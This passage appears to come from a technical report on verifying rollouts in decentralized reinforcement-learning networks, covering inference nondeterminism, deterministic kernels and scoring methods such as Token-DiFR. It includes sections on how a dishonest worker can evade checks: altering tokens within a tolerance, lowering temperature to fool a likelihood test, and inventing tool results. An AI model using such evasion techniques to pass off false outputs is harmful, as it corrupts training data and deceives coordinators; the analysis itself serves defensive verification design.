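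Cankaya ranks number format as the largest cause of differences, followed by the method of computing attention (the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens) and then GPU type. Batch size and the way matrices are split among GPUs had smaller effects. An open network is likely to have all these differences at once. INTELLECT-2 accepted workers with four consumer graphics cards, which would differ from a worker with a single data-centre GPU in GPU type, the way matrices are split and probably batch size.

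### How often honest rollouts differ

The following four experiments measured how often these small differences change the text. Three used greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. The measurements contradict the assumption in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generated 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common completion appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, which shows that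 batch size had caused the differences.

LMSYS ran a similar test on an 8-billion-parameter model, varying the batch size and the mixture of prompts. In 50 trials, standard software produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt.

Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. On the 500 problems of MATH500, a standard mathematics test, the model's outputs differed between at least two configurations for over 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The final answers also differed, so two honest workers can report different rewards for the same task. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 configurations was about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. Its answer length had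 a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

Cooper and colleagues tested three smaller models on an A100, an L40S and an H100, with the same software and a batch size of 32. The ranges below cover the four sets of mathematics and science questions they used.

| Model | Problems with different text on at least two GPU types | Mean position of the first different token | Pairs of runs that differ on one GPU type |
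|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 31–87% | 65–153 | 12–18% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 71–100% | 99–204 | 0–20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion parameters | 89–100% | 104–208 | 0–25% |

The percentages in the first column somewhat overstate how often two workers would disagree, because a problem counts if any two of the three GPU types produce different text. They are still far higher than those for a single GPU type, where only changes in batch composition could alter the text. This supports BOINC's approach of sending replicas to similar machines, although a quorum would still reject a good deal of honest work.

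### When rounding changes a token

Rounding usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the most likely token is far ahead of the second. It can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". Another configuration gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have".

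Cooper and colleagues developed a simple model of such flips. They define the margin *g* as the difference between the two highest logits, measured in nats. At temperature 1, a token that leads by *g* nats is *e<sup>g</sup>* times as probable as the second. In the example, "know" led by 0.125 nats in the first configuration and was essentially tied in the second, so the margin moved by about 0.125 nats. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding of a logit in that range could cause this shift.

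Let Δ be the difference in margin between two GPUs. The token flips if Δ is larger than the margin and in the direction that favours the second token. Since the direction is equally likely to be either, the probability of a flip at any one token is

*p* = ½ × P(*g* < |Δ|).

To find out how common narrow margins are, the researchers measured them at 2.6 million positions. The typical margin was large, between 4 and 19 nats depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. For small margins, the probability of finding one below *x* was close to *ρx*, with *ρ* between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. This gives

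*p* ≈ ½ × *ρ* × |Δ|.

A rollout of *L* tokens stays the same only if none of its tokens flips. If flips are independent, the probability that two rollouts diverge is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>.

In BF16, the median difference in margin between two types of GPU was 0.063 nats. With *ρ* = 0.1, the probability of a flip is ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.00315, or about one token in 317. The table shows the effect on rollouts of different lengths.

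| Tokens in the rollout | *ρ* = 0.06 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 27% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Cooper and colleagues averaged over the full range of differences instead of using the median, and compared the formula's predictions with measured divergence. Across 18 combinations of model, test and method, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. The formula is a reasonable guide to the size of the problem but tends to predict too much divergence, possibly because its assumptions are too simple. Margins and rounding errors may be related, and narrow margins may occur close together.

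The formula also implies that if extra precision makes the rounding difference ten times smaller, flips become ten times rarer. A sufficiently long rollout will still contain one, and only exactly equal logits eliminate flips completely.

These figures are for greedy decoding, whereas reinforcement learning samples at a higher temperature. With Gumbel-max sampling and a shared seed, the relevant margin is the gap between the two highest totals after the software has added the noise. The noise can turn a clear lead into a near tie, or a near tie into a clear lead. At temperature 1, the value of *ρ* for a given position works out as

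*ρ* = 1 − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>,

which is also the probability that two workers with unrelated seeds choose different tokens there. Karvonen and colleagues found that such choices differed at 15–24% of positions, so the average *ρ* was about 0.15 to 0.24, somewhat higher than for greedy decoding. If the difference in margin is again 0.063 nats, between 0.5% and 0.8% of tokens will flip. This is close to the mismatch of about 1% that they measured for the models of 8 billion parameters under a shared seed.

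A token that is almost certain contributes very little to *ρ*, while two equally likely tokens give a value of 0.5. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) report measurements that fit this pattern. They ran four models on three Nvidia GPUs and one from Huawei, using different batch sizes, and recorded the probability of each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The results were similar for all the models and GPUs. A worker is therefore most likely to diverge where more than one continuation has a substantial probability, and a rollout with many such points is harder to reproduce than a predictable one of the same length.

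### After the first different token

Once two workers have written different tokens, they are no longer working from the same text, so their logits differ by far more than a rounding error. The shared seed can't make their rollouts match again, because both workers add the same noise at each position but to different logits. If one worker's sentence is longer, its later tokens also fall at different positions and receive different noise. Even two rollouts that give the same argument and reach the same answer can have the same token at only a few positions.

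Both rollouts are valid, because the checkpoint could have produced either one and either could be used for training. A difference between them is a problem only if the coordinator treats it as evidence of a fault. A coordinator that requires identical text will reject most pairs of long rollouts from honest workers.

Long agent tasks are the hardest case. An agent that takes 40 steps and writes 250 tokens at each produces 10,000 tokens, which makes a flip almost certain if the workers use BF16 on different types of GPU. A flip can also change what the agent does. One worker may open a different file or run a different command, and the environment then returns different text, which moves the two rollouts further apart. A perfectly repeatable simulator doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees the same response to the same action.

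The environment can also cause the first difference. Suppose the workers' arithmetic agrees in every bit, but 1% of the responses from a live tool differ between them. If the agent calls the tool 50 times, the probability that at least one response differs is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%.

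## Making honest workers match bit for bit

If two workers' logits are equal in every bit, rounding can't make them choose different tokens. A coordinator that also fixes the checkpoint, the prompt tokens and the sampling seed can then require identical text. Workers can get equal logits by running software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, and some software keeps that order on different numbers of GPUs or different GPU models. They can also keep the standard software and control the batches it processes. Alternatively, the coordinator can leave the workers' software unchanged, record the conditions under which each worker generated its rollouts, and compare only workers whose conditions match.

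### One order of addition for every batch size

Standard kernels add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in its batch, using one core would leave most of the GPU idle, so the kernel splits the row in half, adds each half on a different core and then combines the two sums. If the batch has many rows, every core has enough work, so one core adds the whole row from left to right, which can round to a different total.

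A batch-invariant kernel uses one order for all batches. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of AI agents that write GPU kernels, defines the property formally. If a request is at position *i* in batch *B* and at position *j* in batch *B′*, a kernel *K* is batch-invariant when

*K*(*B*)<sub>*i*</sub> = *K*(*B′*)<sub>*j*</sub>

in every bit, for every request and every pair of batches that contain it. The result then depends neither on the number of other requests, nor on their content, nor on the request's place among them.

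The fixed order slows workers down. A kernel that always splits its sums does needless work on large batches, and one that never splits them leaves cores idle on small batches. LMSYS reports a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version and 34.35% for its own version, in SGLang. The SGLang figure is the average of six tests of an 8-billion-parameter model, which took 24–46% longer than with standard software. A worker that takes 34% longer produces about 26% fewer rollouts per hour.

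Most of SGLang's extra time came from matrix multiplication and attention. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia's standard matrix multiplication with Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernel on one GPU. The standard version reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant one 194 trillion. The batch-invariant kernel did not split long sums and left some of the GPU's newer features unused.

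LMSYS also had to change how SGLang splits long prompts. A server first processes the prompt's tokens together (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). During prefill, SGLang divides long prompts into chunks, and where it cut one prompt could depend on the length of another. LMSYS moved the cuts to multiples of a fixed block size, so attention always sums over the same groups of tokens.

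Later work reduced the overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order. One processes each sequence on a single part of the GPU, which is efficient when there are enough sequences to keep every part busy. The other handles the leftover sequences by spreading each one over several parts. DeepSeek describes the overhead of batch-invariant decoding as negligible. It also replaced Nvidia's matrix multiplication library with its own and reports equal or better speed in most major cases.

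Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee identical results if the server chooses different kernels for different batches. SGLang and vLLM prevent this in their deterministic modes by allowing only one conservative kernel per operation. Detent keeps faster kernels and fixes only the values that determine the choice between them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed six such values, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model needed nine. With these values tuned to the expected workload, Detent took 1.04–1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes.

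Xin and colleagues also tested sampled rollouts, which are what a reinforcement learning coordinator would compare. They generated 512 rollouts at temperature 1 with each of three models, then repeated them in different batches. Every repeat matched the original bit for bit, though throughput was 8–16% lower than with standard software. The probabilities also matched when they ran the finished text back through the model, so a validator with the same setup could require exact equality too.

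SGLang's deterministic mode was less reliable in this test. Its sampled rollouts changed in all 20 trials where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a rule that excludes unlikely tokens. They stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. An honest worker that serves other customers from the same machine could therefore fail a quorum.

Detent's tuned values would have to be the same for all replicas, because different values can change the order of addition. This limits how well each worker can adapt to its own workload. In the worst case Xin and colleagues measured, processing one kind of traffic with values tuned for another took 4.17 times as long as with values tuned for that traffic.

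### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch invariance alone does not make a worker with one GPU match a worker with four, because dividing a matrix among GPUs changes the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by always adding in pairs. With eight partial results, the order is

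((*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>) + (*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub>)) + ((*p*<sub>5</sub> + *p*<sub>6</sub>) + (*p*<sub>7</sub> + *p*<sub>8</sub>)).

A single GPU computes the whole expression. Two GPUs compute one half each and then add the two results. Four GPUs compute one pair each, then exchange their sums and add them in the order the brackets require. The result has the same bits in all three cases. Ordinary software would add all eight numbers from left to right on one GPU, but on two GPUs it would add two groups of four and then combine them, which can round differently.

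The researchers tested these tree-based kernels with random sampling and fixed seeds on one, two, four and eight GPUs, at three batch sizes. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics problems, standard software gave 12 different outputs per problem, one for each configuration. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to 7.87 on average, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to 1. With more than two GPUs, batch-invariant kernels alone did not make outputs match even when the number of GPUs was fixed. Gond and colleagues explain that the usual method of combining results from several GPUs passes them around in a ring and adds them in an order that depends on the request's position in the batch.

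On four GPUs, runs using both measures took 22–63% longer than runs on standard software. Batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10–33 percentage points of the increase, and the tree-based kernels for 5–30.

### Different GPU models

GPU models are harder to reconcile because their matrix circuits, called tensor cores, group and round products in different ways. Cooper and colleagues avoid tensor cores in ReproFuse, their replacement for a model's linear layers, which multiply by the model's weights and do most of its arithmetic. ReproFuse follows four rules:

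1. It multiplies and adds with ordinary FP32 instructions, whose rounding follows a published standard on every GPU.
2. It uses fixed kernel settings and never searches for the fastest ones on the local machine.
3. It divides a long sum into segments according to the sum's length alone, and combines the segments in a fixed order.
4. It uses the same settings and segments for every batch size up to 64 during decoding.

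Cooper and colleagues tested the rules by dropping them one at a time. With all four in place, nine test multiplications gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With tensor cores, the A100 and L40S still matched because they use the same tensor-core instruction, but the H100 differed from both on every multiplication. When the researchers let the number of segments depend on the size of the GPU, as fast software often does, four of six multiplications differed between GPUs.

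The first rule slows computation the most, making a typical multiplication 2.4 times slower during decoding and 5.6 times slower during prefill than with the tensor cores' 19-bit format. ReproFuse still ran complete tests 1.17–3.1 times faster than Yuan and colleagues' earlier method, which also computes in FP32 but makes a temporary full-size copy of the weights.

With ReproFuse, greedy decoding produced the same text on all three GPUs for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem because one token flipped among 381,426 positions. The H100 computed an exact tie between two tokens, while the other GPUs computed a gap of 0.0000038 nats. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to attention in the model's first layer, which ReproFuse does not control.

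Complete models therefore do not yet match in every bit. The gap between the top two logits was identical on the A100 and the H100 at only about a tenth of positions. But the median shift in this gap was 0.0000079 nats, about 8,000 times smaller than in BF16. If sampled rollouts have the same shift and *ρ*, the density of near ties, is 0.2 per nat, the formula for flips predicts that about 0.8% of 10,000-token rollouts will diverge, compared with almost all of them in BF16. A coordinator that compares only tokens could accept the 0.8% rate and occasionally use a tie-breaker.

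RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, also fixes the order of arithmetic operations so that different hardware produces the same bits. Its overhead is under 30% on large matrix products and about 60% on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Gensyn uses RepOps in Verde, a protocol for settling disputes between workers, because Verde requires honest machines to agree exactly.

### Controlling the batches

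At a fixed batch size, most standard kernels give a request the same result whatever its position in the batch and whatever the other requests contain. Zhao and colleagues call this property position invariance, and it is weaker than batch invariance. Their system, CoRun, keeps the fast standard kernels and gives them batches of constant size. It runs the prefill of each prompt alone. During decode, it pads every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, which was 256 in their tests. It also ties the random draws to the request instead of its place in the batch, since requests move when others finish.

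A few operations still need special treatment, so CoRun switches off the splitting of attention sums during decode and combines results from several GPUs in a fixed order. Even so, one decode step for 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, compared with 88.4 in vLLM's batch-invariant mode and 19.4 with standard software. Over whole workloads on three large mixture-of-experts models, CoRun's throughput was 15–324% higher than the batch-invariant mode's.

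The dummy entries waste computation when few requests are active. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when it padded the batch to more than 64 places. This can happen in reinforcement learning when only a few long rollouts are still running. All replicas also need the same fixed batch size, so a worker with little memory could limit more powerful workers to smaller batches than they could handle.

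*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into length classes and pads each one to the width of its class, so several can go through prefill together instead of running alone, without changing one another's numbers. This added only 0.5–0.8% to the running time of standard PyTorch batching. The guarantee covers greedy decoding at one fixed batch size, although the researchers expect CoRun's treatment of random draws to work with it.

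LLM-42 lets batches vary and corrects the consequences:

1. The server runs the prompt's prefill in a repeatable way.
2. It generates a window of tokens, such as 64, with standard kernels in ordinary changing batches.
3. It replays the window in one pass of fixed size, which always adds in the same order.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and takes the next token from the replay. It discards the rest of the window and resumes from there.

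The replay also overwrites the stored intermediate results that the model uses to compute later tokens, so two workers with the same type of GPU can get different results during fast generation and still finish with the same text.

Longer windows make the replay more efficient but waste more tokens after a disagreement. Gond and colleagues found that the server had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. They therefore replay short windows from several requests together. When every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads.

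Two other groups got worse results. When every request had to be repeatable, Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than both CoRun and the batch-invariant mode, and Xin and colleagues found its median response time 3.9–5.1 times as long as Detent's. This may be partly because its competitors had improved. SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the version Xin and colleagues used as in the older one LLM-42 was built on. LLM-42 is also designed for services where only a few requests need exact results and the others can skip the replay, whereas a quorum needs the replay for every rollout.

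The replay also fails more often with mixture-of-experts models. Zhao and colleagues found that it rejected 18% of generated tokens for a Qwen model of 8 billion parameters, 24% for one of 32 billion and 45% for a mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion. They suggest that a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts, after which the two runs perform different calculations.

### Recording the conditions

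Unmodified software usually repeats its results exactly under the same conditions, so a coordinator can record the conditions instead of changing the kernels, and the software still runs at full speed. Cankaya lists the conditions as the GPU model, the exact weights and their number format, the software versions and any custom kernels, the parallel layout for prefill and for decode, and the batch size at every step. Only the batch size normally changes during a run. Recording it takes one whole number per step, or somewhat more if the server mixes prefill and decode in the same batch.

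The main exception is again software that uses atomic additions, which add partial sums in the order they arrive. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with compressed weights gave identical results across runs with one kernel, but not with another that used atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model in Cankaya's tests that never gave identical results, also because of atomic additions. Three other mixture-of-experts models gave identical probabilities in repeated runs with about 120,000 tokens of context. A coordinator can therefore avoid most of these failures by specifying which kernel workers use.

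Qi and colleagues found another exception on an H100, where Nvidia's default cuDNN attention software produced two different outputs in four greedy runs of the same prompt, each with a batch size of one. At the 280th token, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. Disabling that software made the runs identical. A coordinator should therefore run the same task many times on a configuration before accepting it, even if every item on Cankaya's list is fixed.

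Workers in a quorum also have to use the same batch sizes. If the first worker generated a token in a batch of 37, the second must also generate it in a batch of 37. The simplest way is to give both workers the same set of tasks, such as all 16 attempts in a GRPO group, and have them run nothing else. If the server's schedule depends only on the tasks and not on timing, the batches will have the same size at every step. However, the coordinator will have to repeat the entire set to check a single suspicious rollout.

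Exact repetition also allows a stronger check than comparing text. Cankaya proposes hashing the model's internal values at the end of a long sequence, which reduces a large set of numbers to a short code. This works like the residue in a prime test, because a worker that ran a different model or used a different type of GPU would almost certainly return a different code. The check requires every bit to match, so the differences between GPUs that remain with ReproFuse would make honest workers fail.

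### A smaller pool of partners

Recording conditions leads to grouping workers by GPU model, layout and software, much as BOINC's homogeneous redundancy groups them by processor and operating system. The coordinator can tell everyone which software and batch size to use, but it can't change the GPUs they own. Each additional condition that workers must match leaves fewer of them able to check one another.

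Suppose one dishonest operator runs 50 of a network's 1,000 workers. All 50 have the same GPU model, layout and software, and return identical false rollouts. The coordinator gives each task to two workers, and to a third if their results differ. The table shows what happens to the dishonest workers' group as the coordinator adds conditions, assuming that the other groups are honest and that each group receives tasks in proportion to its size.

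| Workers must share | Workers in the group | Operator's share of the group | False results accepted in the group | False results accepted in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| GPU model | 200 | 25% | 16% | 3.1% |
| GPU model and layout | 100 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| GPU model, layout and software version | 60 | 83% | 93% | 5.6% |

The operator controls nearly every vote in the smallest group without adding any machines, and the ten honest workers there usually lose. Grouping can also leave a worker with no partner if nobody else has the same setup.

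Slower software can therefore be worth using, because it lets the coordinator merge groups. Tree-based kernels let it group workers with different numbers of GPUs, and RepOps and ReproFuse let it group workers with different GPU models. In this example, merging all the groups would cut the false results accepted in the network from 5.6% to 0.7%. But these methods require every worker to run the same kernels, and a vote can't expose a bug that all workers share.

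### Costs and remaining gaps

The costs in the table below come from different models, GPUs and comparisons, so they do not rank the methods exactly.

| Method | What it holds equal | Measured cost | Remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang (LMSYS) | Order of addition at all batch sizes | 34.35% longer on average | In 2025, no mixture-of-experts models and at most two GPUs per model |
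| Detent (Xin and colleagues) | Choice of kernel at all batch sizes | 4–17% longer per token | Same GPU model, layout and tuned values |
| Tree-based kernels (Zhang and colleagues) | Order of addition on one to eight GPUs | 22–63% longer, including batch-invariant kernels | Compressed weights; tests covered no mixture-of-experts models |
| RepOps (Gensyn) | Order of operations on different hardware | Under 30% on large matrix products; about 60% on a small model | Workers need the same library |
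| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | Linear layers on three Nvidia GPU models | 2.4 times slower for a typical decode multiplication | Attention; other vendors' chips |
| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | Batch size during decode | 68% longer in one decode step | Same hardware and layout; slow with few requests |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | Size of the replay | Up to 11% of tokens regenerated, plus the replay | Same GPU model; many rejections on mixture-of-experts models |
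| Recording (Cankaya) | GPU model, weights, layout, software and batch sizes | One number per step | Atomic additions; smaller groups of workers |

Mixture-of-experts models are no longer a general obstacle. DeepSeek, Detent and CoRun all support them, and Cankaya's repeated runs included several. Compressed number formats can still cause mismatches. Xin and colleagues warn that some 8-bit software scales a request's numbers by the largest value in the whole batch. The content of other requests can then change the result even if the batch size stays the same, so workers would need software that scales each token separately.

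Matching results across chips from different vendors remains a larger problem. SGLang's deterministic mode also runs on AMD hardware, but it makes an AMD worker reproduce its own results, not those of an Nvidia worker. Cooper and colleagues expect their approach to work on any chip that follows the FP32 standard correctly, though they tested only Nvidia GPUs. Until someone demonstrates a match, a coordinator should group workers by chip vendor.

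Even with these methods, a live environment can give two workers different responses. The coordinator can save the first worker's tool responses and give them to the second worker, which should then produce the same tokens. This confirms that the model produced the first worker's tokens from those tool responses, but not that the responses were genuine. A dishonest worker could invent a passing software test result, and the second worker's tokens would still match.

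## Comparing results that do not match exactly

Many networks cannot make all their workers run the same kernels on the same type of GPU, so exact matches are rare. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, using greedy decoding. None of the services' answers exactly matched the output of the researchers' own copies of the models.

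When workers' results do not match exactly, a coordinator can still compare them in two ways. It can give the workers the same sampling seed and tolerate small differences, or let them draw tokens independently and check only whether their results follow the same overall pattern.

### Scoring the claimed text

Counting the tokens that two rollouts share is a poor way to tolerate small differences, because one changed token can change everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore have the checker run the worker's finished rollout through the model in a single pass, called a teacher-forced recheck, which takes less computation than generating a new rollout. The pass gives the logits at every position, based on the tokens the worker reported. If the checker would have chosen a different token at position 50, the difference counts only once, because the checker still uses the worker's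 token when it computes the logits for position 51.

The checker then uses the shared seed to add the same Gumbel noise as the worker, and finds the token it would have drawn. If *t* is the worker's token and *c* is the checker's, the score for that position, Token-DiFR, is

δ = (*ℓ<sub>c</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>c</sub>*) − (*ℓ<sub>t</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>t</sub>*).

The score is how far the claimed token's total falls below the total of the token the checker would have drawn. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, worker A's totals were 3.00 for "then", 1.81 for "so" and 1.01 for "hence". With that seed, "then" scores 0, "so" scores 1.19 and "hence" scores 1.99. Rounding could easily explain a score of 0.02, but it is very unlikely to explain one of 1.19.

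Karvonen and colleagues cap each score so that a few outliers can't dominate, average the scores over many tokens, and flag the worker if the average exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using rollouts from trusted machines, which can include every type of GPU the coordinator wants to allow.

The checker can be the coordinator or another worker. A worker acting as the checker should return the logits it computed, not just a verdict, because it could guess the verdict.

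### What the score detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested the score in their shared-seed experiment, where most honest setups matched at over 98% of positions. They collected hundreds of thousands of tokens from each setup and deliberately introduced faults: a wrong seed, weights stored in 4 bits, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and an 8-bit cache, which stores the intermediate results from earlier tokens less precisely. The table gives the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty worker scores higher than a batch from an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with honest workers on two types of GPU.

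| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

With about 300 tokens, the score separates rollouts generated with 4-bit weights from honest ones almost perfectly. To detect 4-bit weights while flagging at most 1% of honest batches, the coordinator needs closer to 1,000 tokens, and for the 8-bit cache it needs closer to 10,000. For small faults, the coordinator therefore uses the score to test a whole batch of short rollouts and can't tell which of them is false.

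The score misses the temperature change because the change causes only small gaps. If the worker picks token *t* at a temperature of 1.1 and the checker picks *c* at 1.0, the score can be at most 0.1 × (*g<sub>t</sub>* − *g<sub>c</sub>*), a tenth of the difference in noise. With this change, only one token in 1,000 scored above 0.21 in the test. When an H200 checked honest workers on A100s, one token in 100 scored above 0.61, so rounding errors hid the change. When the checker used the same GPU type and software as the worker, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

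### What a tolerance lets through

A threshold that accepts every honest setup may also accept a dishonest one. For the 30-billion-parameter model, honest rollouts from Hugging Face software averaged 0.06 against a vLLM checker, while rollouts with 4-bit weights averaged 0.05. A coordinator that allows both Hugging Face and vLLM would therefore have to accept the 4-bit model too. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model. The two 8-billion-parameter models did not have this problem, because their honest rollouts averaged below 0.005 and their 4-bit rollouts averaged 0.04–0.05.

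They suggest a simpler way to set the threshold, by deciding how large a fault is acceptable. For example, the coordinator could run its own model with an 8-bit cache and accept any worker that deviates no more than that. A high score then means only that the worker differs from the reference. One of the five companies mentioned earlier scored close to the 8-bit reference, the format it advertised, and the two with the older prompt template scored higher.

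A tolerance also lets a saboteur change some tokens without being caught. Honest scores for the 30-billion-parameter model on A100s averaged about 0.02 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Over 5,000 tokens they add up to about 100, and if the scores are independent, a threshold of about 141 rejects 1% of honest rollouts. If each token's score is capped at 4, a worker could replace ten tokens with anything it liked and still pass about half the time. A worker with the same GPU type as the checker would have a total near zero without any changes, so it could replace about 35. The right model can write the rest of the rollout, and those tokens will score normally because the checker also reads the altered text.

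The coordinator can make this harder by looking at the largest scores as well as the average. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that replaced 1% of the model's choices with a random pick from its two most likely tokens. The average score did not reveal the bug in the 30-billion-parameter model. When they counted only scores above the 99.99th percentile, they could perfectly separate faulty batches from honest ones using 10,000 tokens.

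The coordinator can't reject a rollout just because it contains an "impossible" token, meaning one that the checker's sampling filter excludes. The tests used common filters that exclude unlikely tokens, and rounding can push a token across the cut-off. The checker's filter excluded about 0.04% of the tokens that honest workers had drawn from the Llama model. At that rate, about a third of honest 1,000-token rollouts would contain at least one such token. Sampling without these filters would avoid the problem.

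### Fooling a likelihood test

A simpler test needs no shared seed. The checker takes the probability *p* that its model gives to each claimed token and averages −ln *p* over the rollout. This average, the cross-entropy, is usually higher when a different model wrote the text, because some of the tokens are less likely under the checker's model.

A worker using 4-bit weights can cancel out the rise in cross-entropy by lowering the temperature, so that its model picks likely tokens more often. Honest rollouts from one of the 8-billion-parameter models had an average cross-entropy of 0.38, compared with 0.40 for 4-bit weights. At a temperature of 0.89, the 4-bit average dropped to 0.37, and detectors based on cross-entropy did little better than chance. The average Token-DiFR score rose from 0.05 to 0.06, because the lower temperature made tokens differ even more often from those the seed required.

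The topic also affects cross-entropy. A list of consecutive numbers has much lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even if the right model wrote both. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend computing cross-entropy alongside Token-DiFR, since it adds almost no overhead and detected the change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

### Other measures of similarity

Workers can also submit a compressed record of the model's internal values. In Activation-DiFR, another method from Karvonen and colleagues, the worker and the checker each multiply the thousands of values at a token by the same random matrix to get a short list of numbers. The checker then measures the distance between the two lists. For the 30-billion-parameter model, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights, and 16 were enough to detect the 8-bit cache. The record proves that the right model processed the text, but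 not that the model wrote the text, because a worker could run invented text through the right model and submit a genuine record.

Psyche, a network for training models on scattered computers, has a similar problem with a different kind of result. Its workers compute updates to the model's weights, which vary slightly from machine to machine. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a plan to duplicate some of this work and accept two results if they differ no more than honest results normally do. It considers three measures:

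- The Jaccard index is the number of elements that two results share, divided by the number of different elements in both. It ignores their order, so an attacker could shuffle them.
- The Manhattan distance is the total difference between the values. Nous Research warns that an attacker could make changes that cancel out. They can't cancel if the measure adds absolute differences, as it normally does, but the attacker could still concentrate the permitted total in a few values.
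- The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the results differ. It can miss a shuffle that changes few positions.

The table compares three possible results with a first worker's result of 5, 3, 8, 1.

| Second result | Jaccard index | Manhattan distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8, 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5, 3, 8, 9 | 0.6 | 8 | 1 |
| 5.1, 3.1, 8.1, 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |

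The Jaccard index treats the first result as identical even though two of its values are swapped. The third result differs only slightly, as rounding might cause, but it scores worst on both the Jaccard index and the Hamming distance. Psyche can reduce this problem by sending only the positions and signs of the largest components of an update, so small differences in size disappear.

Nous Research argues that combining all three measures makes manipulation much harder, but calls practical verification an open problem. A strict limit rejects honest workers, while a loose one lets an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Nobody yet knew how much influence an attacker could gain this way.

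Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025), in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*, propose comparing texts by meaning. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the coordinator computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. A value near 1 means the texts are similar. They chose this approach because they considered exact recomputation on GPUs impossible. Later work on repeatable kernels has shown that it is possible.

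Comparing results by meaning is probably too loose for training data. A smaller model can give the same explanation in other words, and one poisoned sentence in a long, correct answer would barely change the embedding.

### Copies and fresh samples

When two workers share a seed, the second repeats the first's work, which lets the coordinator check the result but adds no training data. If the workers use different seeds, each produces a new sample for training, but the coordinator has no reason to expect the samples to match.

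Suppose the coordinator has enough compute for 32 rollouts of one prompt. If it runs each rollout twice, it gets 16 different attempts. Adding the copies to the GRPO group would not help, because the mean, the standard deviation and every advantage would stay the same. On a hard problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 56% with 16 different attempts and 81% with 32.

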